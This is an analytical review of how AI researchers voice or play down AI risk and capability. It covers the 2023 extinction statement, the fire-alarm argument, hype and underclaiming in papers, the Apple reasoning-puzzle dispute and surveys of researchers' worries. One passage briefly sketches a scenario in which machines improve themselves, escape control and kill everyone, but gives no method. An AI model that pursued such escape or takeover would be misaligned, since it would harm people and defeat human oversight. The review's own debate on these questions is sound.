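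The Center for AI Safety introduced its *Statement on AI Risk* by explaining that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. Hendrycks had kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign.

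The sentence therefore gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50. The press release conceded that it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, but it also claimed that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. This overclaimed, because signatures show only what the signatories are willing to endorse. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, made a similar leap in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* when he took the statement to show that it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real.

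Others rejected the warning or tried to moderate it. That spring, current and former leaders of AAAI had published a letter offering a "balanced perspective" on AI's benefits and risks. In July, more than 1,370 people, including company founders and academics, signed a letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'" (Fortune, 2023). They declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. This flat denial was at least as hard to support as the warning, and the condition they attached weakened it, since many who feared extinction were worried that people would make the wrong decisions.

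### The charge that skeptics protect their standing

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that embarrassment stops people from giving warnings. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Five of the eight groups of three real students reported nothing. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, and had decided independently, about 98 per cent of groups would have reported it.

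In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so everyone saw calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because experts will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists, and that people who wait until worry is respectable will therefore wait too long.

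Yudkowsky argued that a technology can feel as remote two years before it arrives as it does fifty years before, even to its inventors. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky conceded that other people had said "fifty years" and been right.

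Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two said nothing. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers. One said no robot would be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months one reached about 70.

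He concluded that the earlier confidence had been "socially desirable verbal behavior" rather than the product of any model of progress. The silence suggests that the panelists had not worked out their forecasts in detail, but it does not show that they wanted approval, since a person can sensibly believe that a goal is distant without knowing the order of the steps towards it.

The smoke experiment has another limit as an analogy. The experimenters made the smoke, so the students who sat still were in no danger, although they could not have known that. The experiment shows that people copy each other's reactions, but it does not show which reaction is correct. In a community where everyone is alarmed about AI, the same mechanism would discourage people from staying calm.

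Stuart Russell described a more direct kind of resistance in a passage that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He wrote that when technical audiences first hear about AI risk, some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept that it is real but argue that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that it is "best not to mention" it. Russell called some of the denials wishful thinking but granted that others were more substantial.

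Yampolskiy collected critics' names for concern about AI risk, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He also reported that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led senior researchers to contact its writers with worries about its effect on AI research funding. This is the most direct evidence of pressure in these publications, though it is brief and anonymous. Yampolskiy's own label, "AI risk denial", is somewhat unfair. He defines it as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, but he largely means the consensus of AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the subject because they were worried. He does accept "skepticism" as the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker.

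In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicized skepticism, which has some other aim. His model for the second kind was the tobacco industry, which spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. He suggested that AI companies might do the same, with the advantage that many experts on AI risk work in the AI industry. Baum also described a milder academic version, in which researchers play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. He found only hints of either, thought that much of the existing skepticism was honest, and took no side on whether it was correct. He noted that a company might also express concern about AI risk to look responsible and escape regulation.

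The academic version rests on the fear of another AI winter. If talk of superintelligence raises expectations that the technology fails to meet, funders may abandon ordinary AI research as well. The earlier winters make this fear understandable, but they followed failed products and unmet promises, not warnings of danger. Baum also noted that by 2018 AI was earning enough money that it hardly needed defending. The prospect of a winter gives researchers a reason to keep quiet about a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

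### The charge that talk of AGI is unscientific

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) called on other researchers to "stop making unscientific AGI performance claims". They appealed to the norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton listed in 1942. These include disinterestedness, which forbids self-interested motives, and organized skepticism, which requires scientists to examine claims with detachment before judging them. They argued that commercial pressure, overloaded conferences and the human tendency to see minds in objects encourage researchers to inflate results. They did not accuse these researchers of lying, because they thought people are "very prone to genuinely believing" that a machine has done something human.

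Its main example is a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They fed place names to the language model Llama-2, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting a place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The probe worked, and the study went viral with the claim that language models learn literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark softened the claim after criticism.

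Altmeyer and colleagues replied with a small, untrained neural network. They gave it data about places, including coordinates blurred with random noise, and added many irrelevant features. A linear probe on the network's activity still produced a rough world map. They also applied principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data, to interest rates on US government bonds. The two main components closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Nobody would call principal component analysis intelligent, so finding a meaningful pattern inside a model cannot by itself be evidence of AGI.

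That argument is sound, but the map experiment proves less than it may seem to. The untrained network received the coordinates as input, whereas Llama-2 received only names and had to get the locations from its training. The experiment therefore refutes an inference from maps to general intelligence but leaves open what Llama-2 had learned. The paper also covers only claims about capability, not whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

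Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made a broader attack in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that researchers have a special duty to help the public separate hype from reality, and that AGI makes this harder because nobody agrees on what it is. They also argue that a vague goal leads to vague experiments. If a paper does not say in advance what result would count against it, researchers can present almost any outcome as progress towards AGI. The term also creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people who want different things appear to share a goal.

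Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that a disputed concept is not always a bad one, and that privacy and fairness are disputed too. One definition they criticize, OpenAI's "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is easier to check than most, though it reduces the purpose of the research to money. The lack of an agreed definition of AGI weakens warnings less than claims of success, because the 2023 statement did not use the term and a system would not need every human ability to be dangerous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the long neglect of deep learning as a case in which gatekeeping and luck steered research for bad reasons. People who worry about AI risk use the same episode to show that a field's consensus can be wrong.

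*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) concentrates on who benefits from deep hype, which it defines as promises to transform civilization at some undefined future date. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but nobody can check these promises now, so they can attract money for much longer. The paper argues that investors and technology leaders use them to make regulation seem obsolete and private companies seem like humanity's proper guardians. Fear of extinction helps them do this, because an investor who claims to protect humanity from it can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

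The paper is a theoretical essay based on statements by leading figures in AGI. It explains well why vague promises last, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular promise is false. Many AGI forecasts have dates, and the theory of deep hype does not predict that a researcher would forecast human-level AI by 2030 and risk being proved wrong.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses the term "glosslighting" for the practice of giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition while benefiting from its ordinary meaning. One example is "alignment", which suggests harmony between machines and human values but in practice often means training a system on people's ratings of its answers. Another is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's title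 states without quotation marks that the method "elicits reasoning", but the paper leaves open whether the model is really "reasoning", a caveat that can be used to answer critics.

This can lead writers to overclaim without writing a false sentence, and it can also lead them to underclaim. Someone who insists that a model only produces likely text, and therefore cannot "deceive", may draw attention away from the practical question of whether its output misleads people.

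### Whether either charge bears on the truth

Each camp accuses the other of being unscientific. Whichever is right, both are doing boundary-work, which means drawing a line between science and non-science. The word "unscientific" covers several complaints, which differ in how they bear on whether a claim is true.

Some critics object that an inference fails. Altmeyer and colleagues, for example, showed that a map inside a neural network is not evidence of general intelligence. This removes a piece of evidence without showing that the conclusion is false. The criticism would hold even if later systems became far more capable, because the original evidence would still have been too weak.

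Etzioni and Dietterich objected that no data or experiment could settle Bostrom's claim. Nobody could run an experiment to show that superintelligence would be safe either, so the AAAI panel's "low likelihood" had the same weakness. The objection still has some force against detailed scenarios. A scenario in which machines improve themselves, escape control and kill everyone becomes less probable with each step it requires. Skeptics are entitled to ask for evidence for every step, though even a small probability of extinction could justify precautions.

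The remaining complaint is that a speaker has something to gain, which affects how much weight their statements deserve. In an invented example, a listener starts with even odds that the risk is high. Researchers under no pressure dismiss the risk 90 per cent of the time if it is low and 10 per cent of the time if it is high. If one of them dismisses it, the listener should lower the probability of a high risk from 50 to 10 per cent. If social pressure makes researchers dismiss even a high risk 60 per cent of the time, the same dismissal should lower the probability only to 40 per cent.

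When researchers dismiss AI risk under pressure to appear respectable, their dismissal is weaker evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. Likewise, a warning from someone who profits from warnings deserves less weight, though that does not show the danger is unreal. This applies to company executives, whose warnings some critics regard as advertising.

### What the texts reveal about motive

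Conitzer and Hendrycks both explicitly said that social pressure affects what researchers say about AI risk. Both were describing other people, and both wanted researchers to engage more with the subject. Etzioni and Dietterich, whose reluctance Conitzer was explaining, gave methodological reasons for it. Their published statements don't show whether they held those reasons sincerely, had learned to give them in a field anxious about its reputation, or both.

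Commercial interest alone does not predict who signed the extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had similar reputations, had seen the same advances and had all signed the mild letter of 2015, but only Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. Their employers might explain the difference, since LeCun worked for Meta, while Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was at a university. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and they had at least as much commercial interest in AI as LeCun did. Sincere disagreement explains the split between the three researchers at least as well as commercial interest does.

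LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to describe the foreseeable effects of ambiguous language and the incentives that reward it, whether or not a speaker means to deceive. This lets them criticize a word without establishing the speaker's intent, but their analysis cannot show what that intent was. They go further when they state that McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" to attract attention and secure funding. McCarthy's own words partly support this claim. In his televised debate with Lighthill in 1973, he said that he had invented the term when "trying to get money for a summer study", though he later gave other reasons, such as a wish to state the aim boldly. The evidence of a financial motive therefore comes from McCarthy's account of the name rather than from the name itself.

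Drafts of the AAAI panel's report might show whether anyone softened or sharpened the passage on loss of control, and for which readers. A list of the people who declined to sign in 2023, with the reasons they gave at the time, would help distinguish those who thought the risk was small from those who were afraid to be seen worrying about it.

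## Exaggeration and understatement in research papers

The researchers whose signatures make news are few and mostly famous. Thousands of others make their public claims in papers, usually about one program or method rather than the future of humanity. A paper contains the evidence for its claims, so readers can check whether the claims match the evidence.

### How boldly researchers write

Strong results justify strong language, so bold wording alone does not show that a paper exaggerates. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) therefore held the results fixed and asked how else someone could have described them. They studied 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

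For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results and left out the narrative. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each as a different persona and within 15 words of the original abstract's length. Some personas were types, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or an overly cautious statistician. Others imitated real people, including Hinton, LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI.

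Another model, GPT-4o, acted as judge. It received two abstracts of the same paper and had to pick the one with the "stronger, more sensationalized, and over-hyped claim". The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a single scale, much as a chess rating summarizes wins and losses. Each persona has a strength, and if persona A has strength *a* and persona B has strength *b*, then

P(the judge picks A as bolder) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

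A persona's score is the natural logarithm of its strength. A one-point lead therefore means about 2.7 times the strength, and the judge should pick the leader about 73 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues first placed the personas on the scale by comparing every pair on 20 papers, which took 8,700 judgments. They then compared each original abstract with its 30 rewritten versions, which took another 254,550. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score, so the method pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The originals scored between −4.74 and 4.53.

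To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers recruited 42 people with computer science degrees and gave them 69 pairs of abstracts. About six people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o in 88.4 per cent of cases. The choice of personas also made little difference. When the researchers split the 30 personas into random halves and scored every paper with each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. The human check provides less evidence about the comparisons that matter most, because only 24 of the 69 pairs included an abstract that a paper's real authors had submitted.

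The judge saw the abstracts but not the results, so a high score means only that an abstract is bolder than most other descriptions of the same findings. The evidence may still support its claims, and an author with a low score may be underclaiming. In a cruder test, the researchers had a model compare each abstract with its results and rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 2 or 3. If these ratings are accurate, mild exaggeration is common and gross exaggeration is rare.

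Boldness had almost no correlation with ICLR reviewers' scores (−0.015). But each extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and 3 more mentions in news and blogs, after adjustment for reviewers' scores, subfield and year. An extra point in the average reviewer score was associated with about 89 more citations.

Qiu and colleagues think reviewers look past the abstract because they read the whole paper, which most other readers do not. If so, bold writing helps a researcher little with reviewers but does help with everyone else. The citation figure does not prove this, because the adjustments left out the authors' fame, and a well-known laboratory may write confidently but attract citations for other reasons. Some bold authors may also have been right about the importance of work that reviewers undervalued.

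Abstracts were bolder in applied areas such as computer vision than in theoretical ones. This fits the claim-choice model's prediction that people stay closer to the evidence when others can easily check their claims, but the reason may just be that applied results have more uses to mention.

### What AI writing tools explain

Average boldness fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Competition for attention explains this pattern poorly, since the field grew more crowded throughout. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to AI writing tools.

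Researchers used a statistical method that estimates how much of a large body of text came from language models. Among 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, the estimate was 9.0 per cent for the least bold tenth of abstracts and 20.9 per cent for the boldest tenth. Bold human writing does not seem to inflate the estimates, which stayed below 1 per cent at every level of boldness for 2017 to 2023. Language models also seem to write boldly by default. Two-thirds of the model personas wrote bolder abstracts than the real authors had, although their instructions warned against being "too promotional".

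The study's tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise these tools could explain. The average score rose by 0.4 points, from about −1.0 up to 2023 to about −0.6 afterwards. The method attributed about 15 per cent of recent text to AI. But it attributed only 57 per cent of the persona abstracts to AI, although a model had written all of them, so the true share of recent text may be nearer 27 per cent. The persona abstracts scored on average about one point higher than abstracts from before 2024. If ordinary AI-written text is that much bolder than human text, it would have raised the average by about 0.27 points, or two-thirds of the rise. That supports "largely", but the estimate depends on how closely the persona abstracts resemble what authors write with AI help.

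The paper contains a mild example of what it measures. In its abstract and introduction, it states that AI writing tools "largely" drove the increase, but in its analysis it concludes only that the increase is "more consistent with" wider use of these tools than with a separate change in authors' behaviour.

If language models are responsible for the bolder wording in papers, that weakens one explanation based on researchers' incentives. A whole field's language can become bolder without any change in what researchers want or believe, because many of them accept a model's wording. Their public claims then drift from their private beliefs without the social pressure that defines preference falsification. The drift is still a shared bias, since many authors rely on the same few models.

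Incentives may still affect the wording that authors submit. Someone who expects a bold abstract to attract citations has little reason to tone down a model's draft, and people who want attention may use these tools more. The study cannot separate these possibilities because it estimated AI use for groups of papers, not for individual authors. Comparing models' drafts with the submitted abstracts would show whether authors usually tone down the wording, make it bolder or leave it alone.

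### Weak baselines

A paper with a modest abstract can still rely on an unfair test. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for unfair tests in research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how fluids move, among many other things. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations approximately, and McGreivy and Hakim think speed is the only advantage machine learning might offer. A paper's baseline is the standard method it uses for comparison.

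McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard methods for solving equations, judging them by speed or the amount of computation needed. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because a standard method can also be made faster by making it less accurate. The standard method must also be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, 14 appeared to be fair, and two were doubtful. The articles that broke a rule tended to report larger improvements.

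McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. The most cited of the 76 articles had reported that machine learning was up to 1,000 times faster. Against a stronger baseline it was 7 times faster, which is still an advance. Another article had reported that its method was 1,000 times faster, but it was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-cited articles on simpler problems, so they do not show how often the standard method would win across the whole literature.

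Researchers sometimes leave out a technique's weaknesses. The popular physics-informed neural network is much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem, and researchers who examined a random sample of 60 articles on it argue that its users know this. Only 5 of those articles mentioned its relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned them anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 mentioned that advantage in the abstract.

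McGreivy and Hakim partly blame ignorance, since machine learning researchers often don't know which numerical method is best for an equation. They also say that well-meaning people looking for uses of machine learning take less interest in where it is useless, and that academic promotion and well-paid industry jobs depend on the presumption that machine learning will help science. Ignorance can explain a weak baseline, but not why abstracts leave out speed when the speed results are bad. A more innocent explanation for that is that some of these researchers cared about other uses of the technique, such as inferring unknown quantities from data, where it has had some success.

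The audit covers one subfield of AI research and includes nothing after April 2023. It is compatible with the finding that ICLR's reviewers pay no attention to bold wording, because a reviewer can ignore an author's adjectives and still be impressed by a thousandfold speed-up, especially if the reviewer does not know the standard methods either.

### Bowman's case against underclaiming

Complaints about AI papers have mostly been about hype. Bowman (2022) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, were also making the opposite mistake. Bowman thought they often overcorrected for hype and described the best systems as much less capable than they were.

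His main example began with a sound result. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD in a way that confused programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 on the original test, but only 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer program, XLNet, scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, roughly halving the error rate on the latter. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if nothing had changed. An award-winning 2020 paper cited it to support the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar material is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans".

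That claim had some basis, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder of the two altered versions. An author could have accurately written that the weakness persisted but was shrinking. Citing only the 2017 result left readers unaware that it was shrinking.

Careful analysis takes time, which leads to a less obvious form of the same mistake. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Yudkowsky's panelist had considered hard. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with much the same tools, got 96 per cent of them right.

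Other misleading claims concerned the word "understanding". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted their argument for definitions of meaning as the relation between language and the outside world. By such a definition, even a flawless translation program with a detailed internal model of the world would have no access to meaning if it had learned only from text. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well a system will translate. Yet later papers cited it as evidence that language models performed badly, and one cited it to justify a new training technique that still used only text.

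Researchers also misread tests designed to defeat a particular model. Test writers try out questions on the model and keep those it gets wrong, so its score on the finished test is close to zero by construction. Bowman pointed out that the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, since even careful people sometimes disagree with the majority answer.

Bowman thought all this was dangerous as well as inaccurate. Some researchers may play down a system's abilities to discourage companies from using it, for example because it treats job applicants unfairly. But a company that sees the system working well for its purposes will stop trusting these researchers, and may then ignore an accurate warning about unfairness. The longer-term danger was that governments and researchers who misjudged existing systems would not prepare for powerful ones. Bowman took catastrophic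 risk seriously, though he found none of the arguments for it conclusive. He thought people who rejected those arguments also had a reason to want accurate claims, because correcting a mistaken fear could free money for other research and prevent needless regulation.

The paper shows that underclaiming happened, but not how common it was. Apart from the ten papers on older models, Bowman selected the examples, and he gives no count like McGreivy and Hakim's 60 out of 76. He also stressed that hype remained real and harmful.

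### Ordinary reasons to underclaim

Bowman's explanation, that researchers were overcorrecting for hype, is less convincing than his examples. Academics in many fields play down earlier work, even where there is no hype to correct. One ordinary reason is that a researcher with a new method needs a problem for it to solve, and the problem looks more serious if existing methods look worse. The paper with the new training technique fits this description. Its authors can hardly have wanted to lower expectations of language models in general, since they were offering a better one.

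Other cases look like carelessness. A broad survey may have to describe dozens of results in a sentence each, and its writer may copy an old description without checking whether "state of the art" still applies. Bowman gives another innocent reason for the delay in analysis: researchers often keep using an older model to reproduce effects that others have observed.

Bowman observes in a footnote that overclaiming usually concerns a researcher's own methods, while underclaiming often concerns existing ones. Self-promotion would produce this pattern, whereas people who wanted to lower expectations for the whole field would be modest about their own results too. Deliberate caution may still explain some of the broad statements about understanding, since the researchers who made them often had no rival product to promote. Where self-promotion is the cause, a campaign against hype would not make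 underclaiming worse and might even reduce it, because overclaiming and underclaiming both come from exaggerating the difference between the new method and the old.

### Human parity in translation

In 2018 Microsoft researchers wrote that the quality of their new translation system was "at human parity when compared to professional human translations". Bowman called this an especially clear case of hype because it severely overstated the system's achievement by any ordinary standard for a human-level translator. Sharoff reports in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) that later work found the claim flawed because the experiment was set up inappropriately. "Human parity" also resembles the terms that LaCroix and colleagues criticized, since it can mean equal scores in one experiment but suggests a program that could replace a translator.

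Sharoff adds that the claim "looks much more reasonable in 2025". It was still an overclaim in 2018, because the evidence available then did not support it. The rebuttals were accurate, but after a few years of progress they are out of date too. Someone who cited them today to show that machines translate worse than people would be underclaiming, the same mistake that Bowman found in citations of the SQuAD result.

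Sharoff also counts people who warn of superintelligence as overclaimers, along with technology vendors. That may be fair to anyone who describes present systems as close to superintelligent, but it is less fair to people who warn about future systems, since someone can think today's models are limited and still worry about later ones.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five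 disks and 255 for eight. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too.

On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

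Newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, on BLOG@CACM, Marcus called it "pretty devastating" to large language models, though he noted a weakness in its argument. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed and saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose the models' failings.

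*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was a widely shared reply, and Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It identified a serious error. The Apple group had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every one as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves was so long, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

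The reply had errors of its own, including a miscalculation of how much text the answers needed. At the corrected rate, the models had room for solutions of about 12 disks, but most failed before 9. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had written the paper as a joke and was surprised that people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later account, in which a researcher told him that conference submissions of about this quality were common. Lawsen concluded that his satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". The format of a scientific paper gave the joke some of the respectability of science. Readers who wanted a rebuttal may also have checked it less carefully than they checked Apple's paper.

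Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated part of the experiment and made a more careful criticism. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long to write out, gave the correct procedure, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through the procedure. Chan argued that a person faced with 1,023 moves would also prefer to write a program, and that nobody would conclude from this that the person could not reason. He thought the Apple group had overclaimed, though no more than the average machine learning paper, and he criticized people who had promoted the headline because it suited them more harshly than he criticized the group.

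In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintained that their main findings still held because most models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could reach its output limit.

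Independent tests supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that limits on answer length were not the main obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi.

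Another possible explanation, small random slips, does not fit the pattern well. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95 per cent of the time and is equally reliable on every move of every puzzle. It should then solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 66 per cent of the time (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). The Apple group instead found that models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, so each move seems to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

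The narrow claim, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand even when they had the procedure, has held up fairly well. The broad claim about barriers to reasoning, which made the headlines, went beyond this evidence, because a model that writes a correct program for 15 disks has learned something general about the puzzle. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus replied that the paper "still looks to be basically correct" and dismissed the objections as nitpicking. That is a reasonable defence of the narrow claim only.

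Bowman had proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The Apple group named the models it tested, which were among the leading ones at the time. By Bowman's rule, anyone who cites the paper now should add that its results concern models from early 2025.

### How one field produces both errors

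Many of these papers compare something new with something old, and the comparison can be wrong about either. The articles on differential equations exaggerated the merits of machine learning by comparing it with poor versions of standard methods, so a single sentence could overstate what machine learning can do and understate what standard methods can do. In language research, both sides of the comparison are AI, so a paper that introduces a new remedy by citing an outdated failure can lead readers to overrate the remedy and underrate AI systems in general.

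Qiu and colleagues' scale measures the strength of a claim whether it is positive or negative, so an abstract that calls the reasoning of leading models an illusion could score as high as one that announces a breakthrough. If readers reward bold claims with citations, they may encourage both kinds. As with boundary-work, knowing a researcher's motive is not enough to predict whether they will overstate or understate AI capability.

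Reviewers may add to the imbalance. Bowman thought peer review already restrained overclaiming significantly, but that negative claims could pass as modesty and escape the same scrutiny. Papers that call AGI claims unscientific also focus on exaggeration. McGreivy and Hakim's results suggest that reviewers miss plenty of overclaiming too, at least when it is a flattering number rather than a grand statement. A researcher may therefore find it easy to publish a paper that both reports an inflated speed-up and claims that current AI does not really understand anything.

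Developers report a system's successes when they release it, but analysts report its failures a year or more later. As Bowman pointed out, anyone who surveys the literature will therefore compare the strengths of the newest systems with the weaknesses of an earlier generation. The old failures may look so severe that the new successes seem hard to believe.

Exaggerated and understated claims in research papers mostly concern different quantities, so they do not cancel out. An exaggerated claim about a fluid simulator does not correct an understated claim about a language model. A government that relied on both kinds of paper could spend too much on machine learning for engineering and still be unprepared for what language models can do.

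## Surveys of AI researchers

A research paper shows how boldly researchers describe one result, but rarely what they think about human extinction or AI hype. Surveys collect those opinions from thousands of researchers, most of whom the public never hears from. Two of the largest surveys produced headlines that seem to contradict each other.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was 16 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

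In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) of University College London asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 per cent). Hype (5.1 per cent) and alignment and control (4.0 per cent) also ranked above existential risk.

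| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fieldwork** | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| **Invitations** | About 20,000, to authors at six leading AI venues | 99,516, to authors of AI papers on a preprint website |
| **Payment** | $50 | None |
| **Responses analysed** | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| **Reported response rate** | 15% | 7.6% |

The two response rates measure different things. UCL's 7.6 per cent includes all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis amount to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. The AI Impacts rate is the number of responses divided by the number of working email addresses, and 95 per cent of those responses were complete.

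UCL's 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question, and the team put each reply in up to three of 51 categories. Besides existential risk (3.4 per cent in the detailed table), the categories included alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together, these five categories cover at most 12 per cent of the replies, and less if some replies were in more than one. Some of the replies about alignment concerned ordinary decisions that people hand over to AI. The share of respondents who were mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI was therefore probably above 3 per cent, but still small.

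### How both answers can be true

Suppose a researcher gives human extinction from AI a 5 per cent chance and is almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud this year. The researcher would truthfully answer "5 per cent" when asked for the probability of extinction and "fraud" when asked for their greatest worry. If everyone in the field answered this way, nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry, even though everyone gave it a 5 per cent chance.

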